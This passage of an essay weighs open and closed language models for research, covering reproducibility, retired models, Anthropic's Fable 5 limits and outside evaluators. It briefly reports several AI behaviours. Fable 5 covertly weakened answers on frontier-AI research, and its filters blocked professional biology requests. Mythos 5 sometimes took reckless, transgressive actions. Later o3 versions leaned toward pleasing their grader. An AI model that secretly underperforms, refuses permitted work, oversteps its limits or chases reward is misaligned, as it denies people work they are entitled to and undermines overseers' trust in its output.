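| Compare models | Only if users can also separate the model from the software around it | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if the provider also reveals more than text | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, but may also need the training data or code |

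If a closed model writes a mathematical proof, people can check the proof without the model's weights. Michaelov and colleagues also recommend closed models for studying how AI affects people, because hundreds of millions of people use them. A study of whether chatbots change people's opinions, for example, should test the chatbots people talk to.

Other questions require more than the text a model produces. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell that a camper without a pillow could stuff an old sweater with leaves but not with water. With the weights, the researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives "leaves" and "water". A closed model might answer "clothes", which reveals nothing about either word. Asking it to choose between the two is a different test, because the result also depends on how well it answers questions. Some APIs return probabilities for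 the text the model produced, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that gives them for whichever word a researcher picks, as GPT-3 once did.

Comparisons are difficult because a closed product contains more than a model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 on a test of command-line work. In about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts, a filter stopped it and the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished the task, so Fable 5's score reflects the work of both models.

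A developer can study the internal activity of its own closed model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to reach a user's goal, and that the model's internal activity indicated it recognised these actions as transgressive. Outsiders with only API access can observe the actions but can't check the finding about internal activity.

Researchers need more than a model's weights to run controlled training experiments. To find out what a model learned from a set of documents, a researcher has to train one model with them and another without them, keeping everything else the same. Repeating the training from several random starting points helps show whether a difference is due to chance. Few researchers can afford this with large models, so they usually train small ones or use a project that has published its training data and intermediate versions of its model.

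### When a provider changes or retires a model

A researcher who repeats an experiment through an API may not be testing the same model as before. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can now investigate what changed between them.

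In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), Dong, Locatelli and colleagues measured how often this affects published work. They used an open model, Gemma, to list every model that appears in 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. When they checked 100 papers by hand, the lists were about 95% accurate.

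A study found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of these, 71.6% used at least one version that the provider had since marked for retirement or withdrawn, and 34.3% used at least one that it had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these providers had been shut down.

These figures measure how many experiments nobody can repeat exactly, not how many conclusions are wrong. A paper may have used a retired model as one of ten comparisons, or to label data that the authors then published. Authors have also made the problem worse, since only 14% of mentions of closed models give the exact version.

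In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat published experiments. Of 85 software engineering papers from two 2024 conferences, 18 used OpenAI models and seemed to include everything needed to rerun the experiments. Thirteen of these turned out to be incomplete or unusable. The researchers ran the other five and reproduced two in part, but none in full.

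Dong and colleagues cite this result as showing that none of 85 studies could be fully reproduced, but only five were properly tested. Most of the others were missing code and data, which open weights would not have supplied. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, lists dependence on proprietary APIs among several barriers, including unclear prompts and software packages that change quickly.

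Downloaded weights don't change, so researchers can keep using the same version of a model. But the same weights can give different answers on different processors or with different software. Researchers who rent an open model must also trust the host to run the version it advertises. In Dong and colleagues' data, 19% of the mentions of open-weight models omit even the model's size.

Closed providers could help by keeping old versions available for research. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, so it could restore access to a retired one. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that guarantees lasting access. Until one does, researchers can publish the closed model's raw answers and repeat the experiment on an open-weight model.

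The two groups disagree about how strict journals and conferences should be. Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject a paper that uses a closed model unless it justifies the choice and limits its conclusions. Dong and colleagues want authors to report the model's version, its retirement date and the cost, but they don't want reviewers to reject papers over these details. Dong and colleagues' approach is better for researchers with little money, who may be able to pay for a few thousand API requests but not for a server.

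### How many papers use each kind

Dong and colleagues found closed models in 47.8% of the papers they examined from 2023 onwards, and open-weight models in 53.6%. At the three main conferences, open-weight models appear in 69% to 72% of papers and closed ones in 57% to 63%. The conference shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a quarter of those papers used both.

An older count found less overlap. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models in healthcare, identified 6,198 preprints up to June 2024 that named a particular model in the title or abstract. Only 15% named both an open and a closed model. But a title rarely lists every model in a study, so the count from full papers is better evidence of what researchers use.

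Researchers mostly study small open models. The median size in Dong and colleagues' data was 8 billion weights, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's. Findings about models of that size may not hold for the larger ones that governments worry about. Among papers that used a closed model, 95% used one of OpenAI's, so much of what researchers believe about closed language models may be true only of GPT.

Open weights have not made research equally accessible across countries. In countries where the share of papers using open-weight models was 10 percentage points higher, income per person was 20% to 33% higher, depending on the year. The link between income and the use of closed models was weaker, probably because API customers don't need expensive hardware. These are correlations, but they give reason to doubt that free weights alone will help researchers in poorer countries.

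Access to Chinese models also matters to researchers. Alibaba's open models appear in 8,788 of the papers and DeepSeek's in 3,815, compared with 15,126 for Meta's. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". If Chinese models were banned, American researchers could still use models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Ai2, but those would be poor substitutes in a study of how Chinese models censor answers or write insecure code.

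### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. When a filter stopped a request, an older Claude model answered it and Anthropic told the user. The system card also described a safeguard that users would not see. If someone seemed to be developing a frontier language model, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its help less effective.

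The affected work included preparing a model's first stage of training, linking many processors to train it and designing AI chips. Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the numbers passing through the network to steer its behaviour, or adding a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

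In the system card, Anthropic gave a safety reason for the limits. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that technical limits would also work on people who ignored the terms.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling" and "anti-science" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted Anthropic's right to restrict dangerous biology and hacking openly, but asked why it hadn't used the same kind of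 visible filter for AI research. The difference made him suspect the company was protecting its lead.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) disliked a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a start-up that works on open models, said Anthropic seemed to be telling the public that "we don't trust anybody else to do AI research". Dean Ball called the policy "shockingly hostile" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour.

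On 10 June Anthropic said it would start telling users when the limits applied. Goldman quotes a spokesperson who apologised and said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". In a further statement quoted by Willison, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them until they find a way past. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and stop fewer harmless requests, which had let Anthropic release the model sooner.

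That is an advantage, but the secrecy also affected researchers whose requests Anthropic did not interfere with. Anyone who got a poor answer about training a model had to wonder whether Fable 5 had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. For example, the research firm SemiAnalysis said the model was degrading its work on running AI models efficiently, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026).

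Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. In its apps, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and users would see a notice. The API would refuse them and give a reason, unless the developer had chosen to have another model take over. Anthropic warned that the new filters might block more harmless requests at first. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

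Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called Anthropic's hidden limits a serious mistake but thought the company had legitimate reasons to refuse help with rival frontier models, even if some were commercial. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while denying it to others. The restriction might therefore do more to widen Anthropic's lead than to slow the field as a whole.

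The episode is strong evidence that researchers can't treat a competitor's model as a neutral instrument. If the provider secretly changes the answers, an experiment may measure the provider's policy instead of the model's ability. A visible refusal at least lets the researcher discard the result or switch models. Researchers also reveal unpublished ideas to a company that may be working on the same problem. Anthropic could store Fable 5 prompts for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flagged a policy violation, The Decoder reports. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to research, as it did when the government's export-control order took Fable 5 offline.

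### Rules against building rival models

Other closed providers, including OpenAI and Google, have terms like Anthropic's that forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic spreads its restrictions over several documents. Its usage policy bans distillation, and its consumer terms ban using Claude to build competing products.

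Such a ban clearly applies when a company copies Claude to sell a cheaper chatbot. It applies less clearly when a university with no commercial purpose uses Claude to write training examples for a free model that could still compete with Claude. A cautious team would use an open-weight model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, neither of which restricts what people do with the outputs. Some open-weight licences have been stricter. Meta forbade people to use Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models, and relaxed this rule with Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

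Safety filters restrict research outside AI too. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that Fable 5 still handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". The company planned to give vetted biologists access, but until they get it, some of the scientists who could benefit most from the model can't use its full abilities.

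### Whether closed laboratories still advance research

Companies that sell closed models reveal less about how they build them than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and listed its main sources of training data. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the size, training method and data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some important papers on generative AI by six months. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of broad categories such as public websites and text generated by other models.

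But the length of that document also shows that closed companies still publish a lot, mainly about testing and safety. Anthropic, for example, has described in detail its work on removable modules and on filtering training data. The decline in publishing is clearest for methods that make models more capable, which competitors could copy. These examples can't show how large the decline is, because they aren't a full count of companies' papers.

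Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks this change has done great harm. In *The World Is Something We Make* (Recht, 2026), he argues that machine learning advanced because researchers shared data, code and tests, and competed openly to improve the results. He traces the practice to work on recognising handwritten digits at Bell Labs in the 1960s. He says the field then made "a hard 180" when companies trained language models on material they had acquired illegally and refused to disclose. In his view, competition and safety became excuses for keeping other research secret.

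Recht explains how openness helped more convincingly than he explains why companies abandoned it. Companies have legal reasons to hide their data, but they would also lose money by giving their methods to competitors, and in 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over fears of misuse. Recht also credits open practices with solving protein structure prediction, which won a Nobel Prize in 2024. The prize partly supports the other side, because two of the three winners worked at Google DeepMind. Their system, AlphaFold, depended on the company's money and staff as well as on public data and a public contest.

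People who expect more from closed laboratories point to what scientists can do with the laboratories' models. Dario Amodei argued in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Anthropic's system card reports a small test of that idea. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one.

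Anthropic ran this exercise itself, with only six pairs and no laboratory work, but the results suggest that a strong model can supply some missing expertise. Closed laboratories are probably more useful to scientists who need the most capable assistant available than to people trying to understand how such an assistant works, because the second group needs details that these companies have stopped publishing.

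### Work across the divide

Government institutes are some of the most useful links between the two sides. AISI and CAISI run the same tests on open and closed models, and sometimes get access that ordinary customers don't, such as to a closed model without its filters. For Mythos 5, AISI tested the model's hacking skill, the strength of its safeguards and how well people could monitor its written reasoning. The public learns how open and closed models compare, but outsiders can't repeat the tests on the unfiltered closed models.

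Some independent groups now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope with them, can remove confidential information and can ask them to delay publication. Embedded assessors can learn things they couldn't learn through any API, but other researchers have to trust findings they can't check.

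Joint papers have similar strengths and limits. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), Apollo and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They found that later versions were more inclined to do what they believed their grader would reward. OpenAI doesn't sell the intermediate versions, so a customer could not have discovered this, and nobody else can repeat the experiment without OpenAI's help.

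Public computing services make open weights more useful to researchers who can't afford a server. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar project in Europe run widely used open models and let researchers examine their internal states remotely at no charge. That removes much of the cost of studying a large model. These services don't supply missing training data, and researchers can use only the models the services run.

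Fully open projects give researchers the most information. EleutherAI's Pythia is a set of models of different sizes, released with their training data and many checkpoints saved during training, so researchers can watch an ability appear and compare when it appears in larger and smaller models. Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, extends this openness to a model that reasons step by step. The Marin project also develops its models in public. But all of these models are much weaker than the best closed ones, so researchers can't use them to study the frontier directly.

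Recht wants to narrow that gap by building a fully open model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. He thinks enough people are willing to help and can assemble lawful data, but he sees computing power as the main obstacle. He proposes pooling idle machines and predicts that, within months of the model's creation, researchers would find ways to train it 1,000 times more efficiently. The prediction is speculative, and connecting scattered computers for one large training run is much harder than sharing code.

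Shreeharsh Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, warns that the people who might join an open AI project agree on the means but have different goals. Kelkar compares the project with Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs licensed to universities for as little as $150 in the 1970s. Researchers could read and change its code, and used it to teach students. Free software later began as a campaign for computer users' freedom but ended up mostly serving programmers. An open AI project could face a similar conflict if professors wanted a model they could study and companies wanted one they could sell.
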